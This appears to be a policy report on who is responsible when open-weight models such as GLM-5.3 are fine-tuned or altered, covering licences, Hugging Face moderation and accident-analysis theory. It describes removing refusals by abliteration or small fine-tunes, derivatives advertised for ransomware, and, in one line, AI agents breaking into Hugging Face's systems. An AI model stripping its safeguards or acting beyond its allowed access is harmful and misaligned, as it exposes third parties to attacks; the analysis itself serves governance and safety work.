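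*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while a copy Anthropic altered to remove the safeguards refused only 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the release.

GLM-5.3's refusals had limited the use of its considerable ability to attack software. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model built a complete attack on a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of such abilities, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Vonk explains that CAISI scored the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks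 across all attempts.

The comparison with Claude partly reflects a difference in access, because two of the three techniques rely on access that Anthropic does not give its customers. Those techniques therefore did not test how well Claude's refusals would hold up if its weights were public. The comparison supports AISI's point that control depends on who holds the weights, but it does not show that Z.ai trained its model badly.

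Other evidence suggests that Z.ai's safeguards were weak to begin with, at least in the previous model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test.

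Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. But its finding that a modifier can remove refusals agrees with experiments that other researchers have run since 2023.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. By October 6, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought this weakened the case for banning them, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures later that month prompted Lambert to write *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). However, a disclosure is not an attack, and may come from a defender who found the flaw first. The earlier lack of attributed attacks and the later disclosures don't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed, because Z.ai has no records from private copies that could connect the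 model to an attack.

### Documentation for modifiers

Leveson wants maintainers to receive hazard analyses. For an open-weight model, the closest equivalent is the model card, a document the developer publishes with the weights. It cannot stop someone who wants to weaken a safeguard, but it could help the clinic company, which does not want to weaken one and would probably act on a clear warning.

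A model card for modifiers would need to include the developer's safety results by category and the prompts, judge and settings used to produce them, so that a modifier could run the same tests before and after fine-tuning. It could also list the protections that exist only on the developer's servers, examples of refused requests that modifiers could use to repair the model, and an address for reporting faults.

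Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 describes the model's abilities in this much detail. It reports 16 benchmarks and often gives the sampling settings, the time limits and the websites the model could reach during a test. noze values these notes because they let other people replicate or contest the results. But the card has no safety results and no advice on retraining. The clinic company could check Z.ai's coding scores, but it would have to measure for itself how often the original model refuses harmful requests.

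OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss warns that some users will need to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. But anyone who modifies the model can ignore the card, and a person who downloads a derivative of a derivative may never see it.

### Licences

A licence sets conditions that still apply after release. The licence for BLOOM, an open-weight model released in 2022 by the international research project BigScience, forbids several uses, including providing medical advice and interpreting medical results. Anyone who distributes a derivative of BLOOM must impose the same restrictions on the next user. If the clinic company built its phone system on BLOOM, it would have to consider whether deciding which callers reach a nurse counts as medical advice. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also bans certain uses. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the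 user must then delete the model.

The MIT licence, a short text common in open-source software, has no such list. It allows people to use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under this licence. The licence for GLM-5.3, according to noze, follows the MIT text almost word for word and explicitly permits fine-tuning, but adds one condition. A company that gives others access to the model to run or fine-tune it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

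| Model | Main conditions | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | No use for listed purposes; pass the restrictions on | Somebody sees the application or its output and reports it |
| Llama 3.1 | No use for listed purposes; very large companies need a separate licence | As for BLOOM, though a company's size is often public |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for very large companies that host the model for others | The company advertises the model to its customers |
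| GLM-5.3-Flash | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Somebody inspects a published copy |

Neither of Z.ai's licences appears to forbid removing the models' refusals. A person who strips them from GLM-5.3-Flash and publishes the result complies with the MIT licence if they keep the licence notice. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as GLM-5.3.

Z.ai's extra condition is narrow but fairly practical. Large cloud companies publicly list the models they offer, so Z.ai could notice a breach without access to their computers. These companies can also screen training data and monitor requests, which Z.ai cannot do for copies elsewhere. But the condition does not require a review for a host with $9 billion in revenue, or for a company that only builds the model into particular features of its own products.

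Bans on particular uses are harder to enforce because the breach usually happens in private. BigScience would learn about the clinic company's phone system only if the company publicised it or an employee, patient or journalist reported it. Even then, normally only whoever granted the licence could sue under it. A caller whose chest pain went unreported is not a party to the licence and would have to rely on other law.

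To enforce its license in court, a developer would have to identify the modifier, prove that the tuned model came from its weights, and find a court with jurisdiction over the defendant. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since a training process, not a person, produces them. Without copyright, the developer would need a contract claim, and somebody who got the model from a third party may never have agreed to the contract. A developer that gave its model away might also struggle to show a financial loss. A successful lawsuit could force one defendant to delete one copy. Making developers liable for misuse, as some have proposed, might lead them to take more care before release, but would not give them control over the copies afterwards.

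### The case for open weights

A developer's loss of control also protects users from having their model changed or withdrawn. With a downloaded model, the clinic company could keep using the exact weights it tested, even if the developer retired the model. AISI's list of the benefits of open weights includes private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and a base that providers cannot change or withdraw. A fixed local copy also avoids a problem with hosted models, where an update can cause what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution in every application that relies on the model, meaning that one part of a system changes without the necessary changes to the other parts.

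Open weights also let a modifier inspect the model for internal warning signs, such as a more active toxic persona feature, and repair it without the developer's help. A modifier can also add safeguards that the developer left out. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes derivatives of DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning models that were trained on about 15,000 examples of reasoning that considers safety. This training made the models more likely to refuse harmful requests while preserving their reasoning ability.

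A developer's safeguards sometimes obstruct legitimate safety work. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the filters on leading American models blocked its questions about the attack, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Open models may also spread power more widely. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for them is preventing a mass concentration of power.

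Open models are only partly like Linux, to which supporters often compare them because its many users find and fix flaws. A programmer can read Linux's source code and correct a faulty line, but the cause of a model's bad behaviour may be spread across billions of numbers. Linux distributions also have established channels for security updates, while a company that has fine-tuned a model has to fine-tune the developer's corrected version and repeat its tests before using it. The clinic company would therefore need somebody to follow the developer's announcements and decide when a correction was worth that effort.

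## What host platforms can enforce

A clinic company that retrains an open-weight model might still download the original from a model hub, rent machines to train it, and pay a service to run the result. These host platforms handle the model at different stages, so they have different information and different ways to intervene.

### Distributing, training and running models

Hugging Face has offered a public hub for sharing models, a training product named AutoTrain, and services that run models for customers, all covered by its *Terms of Service* (2022).

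A model hub receives finished weights and the uploader's description of them. It can remove the file, label it, or gate it by requiring users to accept conditions or request access before downloading. Its operators learn about problems from model cards, user reports and automated scans, but they learn almost nothing about what happens after a download.

A company that sells training as a service may see much more. AutoTrain customers supplied their data, and Hugging Face's system trained the new model and stored it privately. With Thinking Machines' Tinker, the customer writes the training program, but the examples still pass through the company's servers. Either company could screen the clinic's 5,000 transcripts and test the tuned model, much as a developer can on its own hosted service. But the company loses control of the finished weights once a customer takes them elsewhere. The size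 of a training job is a poor warning sign, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples. A provider that rents out bare machines normally sees only who is paying and how heavily the processors are used.

Only a company that runs the model can watch how it behaves in use. That company can filter requests, keep logs as far as its contracts allow, and stop the model. Like a developer, though, it probably wouldn't notice that the clinic model was missing reports of chest pain unless the clinic company told it what to look for.

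| Platform | Feedback | Control actions | Usual blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Weights, model card, reports, scans | Refuse, gate, label, rank lower or remove a model; suspend an account | Training data, and use after download |
| Managed training | Training data, settings, new weights | Reject data, stop the job, test or withhold the result | Use after the customer takes the weights away |
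| Rented machines | Identity, payment, processor load | Refuse the customer or shut off the machine | The data and the weights |
| Running models for customers | Requests, answers, usage logs | Filter, slow down or stop the model | How the modifier trained it, and what follows from its answers |

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face is the main case because of its size. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

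Hugging Face's content policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Clear violations are subject to immediate action. The policy applies a stricter test to two other harms, based on what a model could do rather than what someone designed it to do. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

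Hugging Face has ample authority to go further. Under the policy, it can moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, and the 2022 terms allow it to remove anything it has a concern about, at its sole discretion. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also lists milder options than removal for models that the community flags as high risk: lowering their visibility, gating them, asking the uploader to make them private, and disabling access. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body, but according to ConductAtlas, the policy sets no deadlines for resolving complaints about suspended accounts.

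Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company encourages users and uploaders to settle conflicts between themselves, with staff "intervening only when necessary". This approach works best when a model's name or description reveals the problem. People browsing the hub would not notice, for example, that a fine-tuned model hangs up on callers too soon.

Hugging Face's partner Protect AI automatically scans models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These scans look for harmful programs hidden in a model's files, so they do not reveal whether the model will write harmful code when asked.

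To find that out, the hub would have to run the model. Sending 300 test requests to each of 3 million models would produce 900 million answers. Testing only the 6,500 or so models whose uploaders advertise missing safeguards would produce about 2 million. At ten seconds an answer, 30 machines could finish this smaller set in roughly a week, though the largest models would need much more powerful machines than the smallest.

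### Models without refusals

Most models in that group are "abliterated", meaning someone has edited their weights to remove refusals. The method grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. The edit doesn't involve a fine-tuning job, so a company that screens training data would have no data to screen.

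NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the models on the hub. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count misses altered models without them, and it does not measure how capable each model is.

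In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker's article appeared on November 11, the same uploader still had another GLM-5.3 version on the hub, available to users who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claims that this version refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic measured refusal rates of 2% to 12% for its own altered copy. A different uploader offered a GLM-5.3 derivative described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and claimed that the model had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one such model and left others.

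The policy's wording could justify treating the two models from the first uploader differently. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that anyone designed it for attacks, and a security researcher may want a model that will discuss malware. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* applies a similar test to projects that make sexual or extremist material, looking at how a project is configured and marketed. For security work, GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* explicitly allows material with both good and bad uses, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

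But a rule about purpose is easy to evade if moderators judge purpose by the uploader's description. Suppose someone uploads the same weights twice, once "for offensive cyber" and once "for unrestricted research". A moderator who relied on the descriptions would remove only the first, although both files would help an attacker equally. Removing the first still has some value, because its description makes the model easier for attackers to find. However, that description is ambiguous, because companies also hire "offensive" security specialists to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses.

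The policy's wording does not explain why the derivative advertised with ransomware stayed up. Its uploader said it could generate malicious code, which the policy mentions separately from purpose. Enforcement has also been uneven where the rules are clearer. The policy forbids sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises a test in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site made fake nudes without any attempt to bypass their security. Earlier, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed the Xi models but left up equivalent ones of Joe Biden. A clearer rule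 on cyberattacks would therefore help only if Hugging Face also looked for violations and treated similar models alike.

### Whether to take them down

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, says the process turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals can also use. He also objects to safeguards on political grounds, arguing that a few large companies decide what is acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he told NPR, that "will lock in power structures forever".

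People who worry about these models often accept that some uses are legitimate. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, says police could use an altered model to simulate attacks. Hunter worries more about the encouragement users might get from these models than the information. Some abliterated models give cheerful replies to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. The evidence of misuse so far is anecdotal. In one case, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

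Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers offering the finished product to everyone a different matter. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Arditi feels torn, and would like researchers to look for ways to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

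The effect of removing an altered model from a hub depends largely on how hard it is to recreate. With an automated tool, removing a model's refusals can take two commands and a few minutes, so taking down a small altered model would hardly delay anyone. The largest models are harder to alter because they need far more memory than a home computer has. They are also generally the most capable, so a hub that wanted to make attacks harder would probably achieve most by gating or removing altered versions of the largest models. It could approve security researchers individually instead of admitting anyone who clicks to accept conditions.

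### Records of descent

To find every altered version of GLM-5.3, a hub first needs to know which models came from it. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the base model in the model card and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a separate LoRA file), a merge or a compressed copy. The site builds a family tree from these entries, and GLM-5.3's page lists three fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions declared this way.

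Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models using family trees that link models to those they were derived from. They found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, often in violation of the earlier licence, and that model cards get shorter. Restrictions and warnings can therefore disappear even when a model's origin is still recorded.

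The trees are also incomplete, because they depend on what uploaders declare. A private fine-tune like the clinic's does not appear in the public tree, and someone who wants to avoid attention can leave the base model blank. The hub could check an uploaded model's origin by comparing its weights with those of possible parents. If a modifier had added a rank-16 LoRA correction, subtracting an original weight matrix from the new one would leave a difference with at most 16 independent directions, apart from small rounding errors. The difference between two unrelated models would normally have thousands. Full fine-tuning and compression change the weights in more directions, but the new weights usually remain much closer to the parent's than to an unrelated model's. The method fails for distillation, which need not copy any weights.

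Better records would also help people who modify models in good faith. If Z.ai found a fault in GLM-5.3, the hub could alert everyone who had published a derivative. The clinic company, whose model is private, would get the warning only if it had registered that model or followed GLM-5.3's page.

### Copies after removal

A hub can delete its own copy of a model, but not copies that other people hold. Under Hugging Face's 2022 terms, anyone who makes a model public gives every other user an irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute it through the company's services. When a user's account closes, Hugging Face tries to delete the contents of that user's repositories within 90 days, but leaves copies that other users have made.

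Removal can also prompt people to make more copies. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised an archive and moved the models to Hugging Face. Weidmann is working to keep his tool available if platforms start taking down abliterated models.

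Removing malware is easier to justify than removing a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but copies of malware can also remain available after a hub acts. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried a hidden Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before the hub disabled them, and one copy was still available on another platform, Ollama, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Hubs could share exact fingerprints of removed files, but these would miss a copy after any small change to the weights.

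### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia has published more than 500 models there and describes itself as the hub's largest contributor of open models and data. If the purchase goes through, a model developer would own the main distributor of derivative models and would have an interest in how the hub treats rival developers' models.

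Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the Hugging Face hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation but makes no commitment about models without safeguards. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

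EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nvidia and Hugging Face still aim to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, and that Hugging Face would remain independent afterwards.

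## What makes an actor responsible for a modified model

Suppose the clinic's tuned model ends a call in which the caller mentioned chest pain, and the caller dies of a heart attack. The clinic company can say that it only trained the model on its own receptionists' calls. The developer can say that its original model passed such calls on, and a host platform can say that it only ran what its customer supplied. All three statements could be true without settling who was responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings.

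### Four senses of responsibility

An actor may be responsible for a model's behaviour in any of these senses:

- It caused the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would not have occurred without something the actor did or failed to do.
- It had the job of enforcing the safety constraint that the behaviour violated.
- It is to blame, because it acted wrongly and has no good excuse.
- It is liable, because the law requires it to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

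An actor can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A receptionist whose transfers left no trace in the transcripts helped to cause the fault, but nobody would blame the receptionist. A manager whom the company assigned to testing is responsible for it even if no fault ever occurs, and could test competently and still miss a fault. The company might have to pay for an employee's mistake even though its directors did nothing wrong.

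Accountability connects the job to its consequences. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats it as a mechanism in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes it as a forward-looking notion that can have backward-looking consequences. If nobody had the job of testing for missed chest pain, an inquiry could still find causes but would have no agreed duty to judge anyone's conduct against. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists what has to be settled: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

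### Why STAMP starts with the assigned job

People investigate accidents to assign blame or to prevent the next one. Leveson writes in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that "Blame is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one". Investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop once they find a suitable person. They usually choose a "root cause" that is familiar, departs from a standard, has a known cure or is politically acceptable.

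The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, had many possible root causes. A pilot typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon named Rozo. The approach chart used R for Rozo, but the computer used it for another beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the error, including that the captain skipped a check with the other pilot, the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate identifiers, the chart's publisher had not warned airlines about the mismatch, and no worldwide standard covered the databases in flight computers. Each is enough to explain the error, but an inquiry that stopped at the captain would have left the charts and the training unchanged.

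An inquiry could just as conveniently name the clinic company's failure to test its model as the root cause, and it might be right. But if it stopped there, the developer could go on publishing nothing about the effects of retraining, and the next clinic would know no more than this one did. An analyst using STAMP asks which actors were supposed to enforce the constraint, what each of them knew, and why their actions did not enforce it. Leveson expects to find contributing factors at every level of the control structure.

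This approach can't fully replace blame and liability. Leveson's control structure includes courts, whose penalties constrain companies, and a company that never expects to pay for an accident has less reason to test. STAMP also can't determine who should take on a duty that nobody yet has. Ashby's four conditions for control (a goal, the ability to act, a model of the system and the ability to observe it) narrow the choice, since a duty is useless if its holder can't carry it out. But several actors could often meet the conditions if they spent enough money, so developers and modifiers need other arguments about where the duty belongs.

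### The argument from lost control

A developer that has released its weights might argue as follows:

1. An actor can be responsible for a model's behaviour only if it can observe the model and act on it.
2. The developer cannot observe or act on a copy that a stranger has retrained.
3. Therefore, the developer is not responsible for that copy's behaviour.

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but saw preventing it as someone else's job. One compared general-purpose AI work to building a pipe-making machine that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another, who had assembled translation demos from existing components, said the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible.

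In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do after further learning and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Third-party fine-tuning makes prediction even harder, since somebody else chooses what the model learns, but that person might also be held responsible for the result.

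The main objection to the developer's argument is that its first premise ignores the period before release, when the developer had full control. The release was itself a control action. A driver who jumps out of a moving car has no control over it when it hits someone, but is still responsible for the collision. The developer could also foresee some of the results. Since Qi and colleagues' experiments in 2023, any developer could have known how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, and OpenAI planned for this when it tested gpt-oss.

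One reply is that the developer could foresee misuse only in general terms. It might expect somebody to strip out the refusals, but it could hardly expect a clinic's transcripts not to show transfers to a nurse. This reply is correct, and it limits the objection to results the developer could have discovered through reasonable testing or from published research, which include the lost refusals but not the missed chest-pain call.

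A second reply is that another person's free choice comes between the release and the harm. That choice does not by itself clear whoever released the model, because one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. If a stranger uses an altered model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the blame belongs to the attacker, but the releaser may still bear some. Similarly, a pharmacist must lock up the morphine even though any thief would be fully guilty of the theft.

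The benefits of releasing an open model may justify the release despite foreseeable harm, as defenders of open models can argue. Even if the developer decided well, it still has to answer for the decision, and can do so by showing that it tested the model and weighed the results.

The second premise is also partly within the developer's control. Widder and Nafus describe a company that offered its machine learning software both as an open-source download and as a download that required an email address. One participant preferred the sign-up because it let the company know and contact its users. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after a customer used its software in a way the press reported as unethical. An email address would let a developer warn a user, though not control the downloaded model. If not knowing its users completely excused a developer, it could reduce its responsibilities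 by learning less about them.

Data protection law offers a parallel. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's highest court has held that a company that influences how personal data is processed may share legal control over the processing, even if it has no access to the data. But the court does not normally hold a company responsible for stages of the processing it does not influence.

Losing control of a model after release excuses the developer from duties that need continuing control, such as monitoring or suspending other people's copies. The developer is still responsible for what it could do before or at release, including testing the worst case, documenting the model and deciding whether to release it. It is also still responsible for warnings after release, which it can publish without controlling anyone's copy.

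### The argument from making the change

The opposing argument places responsibility with the modifier:

1. Whoever changes a control algorithm must make sure that it still enforces the safety constraints.
2. The modifier changed the control algorithm.
3. Therefore, the modifier is responsible for the tuned model's behaviour.

The first premise reflects good engineering practice. The modifier knows the model has changed, which the developer may not, and can delay using it until the tests are finished. The modifier also usually knows the setting better than the developer does.

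However, the premise fits a maintainer who has the designers' hazard analyses, and the clinic company has none. Its task tests might even give it false confidence, as they would have with Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model.

More documentation may not be enough to solve this. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study was a student building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. The student did not know how the images were collected, or even what the X-ray machine looked like. Widder and Nafus think that better notes on the dataset would not have overcome the student's distance from the data collection, because the student was poorly placed to interpret them.

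Companies in a supply chain may also withhold what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason. It adds that a company may not realise it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along a supply chain an actor can see. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the term to system prompts, where each organisation sees only the prompts it added, although all the prompts together shape the model's answers.

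Ignorance excuses an actor only if it could not reasonably have known better. Warnings about the risks of fine-tuning have been public since 2023. A company that wants a retrained model to decide which patients reach a nurse can test the model with a standard set of harmful requests, hire an expert, or choose not to retrain it. A hobbyist who shares the model with nobody has less to check.

Even a careful modifier would miss some effects, such as misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains an unusual cue. The modifier is then not to blame for the first failure, but it must still watch for failures, because it may be the only party that sees the calls to the model. Having made the change is therefore a better reason to assign the modifier duties than to blame it. It has to enforce the constraints that come from its own use, run the general tests that a competent modifier would know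 about, and stop using the model if it finds a serious fault. These duties do not make it the only responsible party.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can point to different actors. The clinic company made the change and controls how its staff use the model, but the developer probably knows more about how refusals fail. The developer could be given the duty to test for lost refusals, or it could share its knowledge with the clinic company, which often takes less work. Suppose a good set of tests takes 200 hours to write and 5 hours to run. If the developer writes the tests once and 1,000 modifiers run them, the total is 5,200 hours, compared with 205,000 hours if every modifier writes and runs its own.

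### Gaps and overlaps

If the developer disclaims responsibility because it has lost control of the model, and the modifier does so because it doesn't know enough about the model, nobody tests the tuned version. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands", where many people contribute to an outcome and it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, mainly to teams and organisations that combined other people's components into one product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI supply chains make the problem harder, because several organisations each control their own part and typically none controls the whole.

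STAMP treats the problem of many hands as one of coordination. Following Leplat, Leveson describes two places where accidents are likely. One is the boundary between two controllers' areas, where each may assume the other is acting. The other is an area of overlap, where two controllers influence the same thing and their actions may conflict.

Leplat's example of a gap comes from an iron and steel plant. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Another researcher, Faverge, suggested that such problems grow with the number of management levels between the workers and a manager they share. A developer and a clinic company have no common manager. The nearest authority over both may be a regulator or a court, which might hear of the problem only after an accident.

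The loss of the Milstar satellite shows how a gap in responsibility can persist even when people notice something wrong. Someone mistyped a constant on the load tape as –0.1992476 instead of –1.992476, and according to Leveson nobody was responsible for checking the tape's constants once it was installed at the launch site. A week before launch, engineers there noticed unexpectedly low readings and reported them by voicemail and email, but the engineers on both sides eventually agreed that the new tape explained the difference. The satellite cost about $800 million and its launcher another $433 million.

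A company that runs clinics could fine-tune a model and assume that an expected change in its behavior is safe. A nurse might notice that fewer callers with urgent symptoms are getting through, and a manager might answer that the company trained the model to keep calls short. Someone has to be assigned to check whether expected changes are also safe.

Suppose a competent test finds a given fault nine times in ten. If the developer and the modifier both run such a test, and their misses are independent, the fault escapes one time in 100. If only one of them tests, it escapes one time in ten, and if each leaves the test to the other, it escapes every time. An agreement that names one tester is therefore much safer than a vague expectation that both will test.

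Overlaps cause different problems. As an Airbus A320 approached Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and assumed the co-pilot would do the same, but the co-pilot left his on. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a descent mode the pilot did not expect, which contributed to a crash short of the runway. In Leplat's study of the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where people worked together, although these were a small share of work areas.

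In hosted fine-tuning, the developer and the modifier both influence the model, and their changes can conflict even when both are sensible. Suppose a clinic company trains the model to answer questions about painkiller doses, and the developer automatically adds refusal training to every job. The finished model may then refuse those questions. With an open-weight model, the developer no longer takes part, so this conflict disappears, but the gap in oversight can grow because nobody runs the checks that the developer would have run.

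A contract between the two companies can also leave a gap. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool, built by an outside contractor, that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. According to its documents, the city did not track the tool's error rates. Staff might therefore handle each complaint separately and miss a pattern, so the city would not ask the contractor for a correction. This scenario comes from a hazard analysis, not an actual accident. But participants from civil society organisations could not tell from the city's public register which body the contractor answered to.

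### Duties that outsiders cannot verify

A clear division of duties helps other parties only if they can find out about it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined public information from leading AI developers and the law about how these companies control their internal coding agents. They combined published safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation into a control structure for a generic developer, with 21 control relationships. For each relationship, they looked for the controller, its action, the process it controls and the feedback it receives.

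Four control actions had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting the model, or moving its work to a weaker but more trusted one
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also name an officer who can authorise a temporary deployment before a full audit, but they name nobody with the matching power to reduce a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues stress that someone inside each company may do these jobs. Outsiders cannot tell whether a job is unfilled or the company has not disclosed who does it.

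A modifier could face the same difficulty, although the study does not cover customers' fine-tunes. If the clinic company found that the developer's original model mishandled distressed callers, it would need to reach someone with the authority to correct or suspend the model. After an accident, the caller's family could not tell whether an employee had neglected a duty or the developer had never assigned it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of relationships between companies as relatively underdeveloped, which also makes these links hard to trace.

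Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summary figures and giving the full operational data to an auditor in confidence. For fine-tuning, a developer could start more simply, by stating which role receives reports from modifiers and what the person in that role can do about them.

### Four cases

The two arguments give different results depending on who can still control the model. The table applies Ashby's conditions to each model once it is in use. The constraint is that the model must pass on chest-pain reports in the clinic's two cases, must not help with attacks in the hobbyist's case, and must not give dangerous medical advice in the merged model's case.

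| Case | Has the goal | Can act on the model | Has a model of how it behaves | Can observe it in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's hosted fine-tune | Clinic company | Clinic company and developer | Each in part: the company knows its callers, the developer knows the original model | Each in part: the company can learn outcomes, the developer can see requests and answers |
| Clinic's fine-tune on open weights | Clinic company | Clinic company | Clinic company, as far as its tests and the model card go | Clinic company |
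| Hobbyist's model without refusals, misused by a stranger | Developer and model hub, perhaps | Stranger | Hobbyist and stranger, roughly | Stranger |
| Merged model with five ancestors | Whoever puts it into use | Whoever runs a copy | Nobody fully: the publishers of the five know one part each | Whoever runs a copy |

In the hosted case, the clinic company and the developer can control the model well only if they share what they know. The company should state the chest-pain constraint, test it with scripted calls and report failures. The developer should run its general safety tests on the tuned weights and act on the company's reports. The company has a fair excuse for not noticing that ten of its 5,000 transcripts concealed a transfer, but a much weaker one for skipping thirty scripted calls about chest pain, an obvious danger for a clinic. The developer would be to blame if it ignored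 a report or failed to run a check it had promised.

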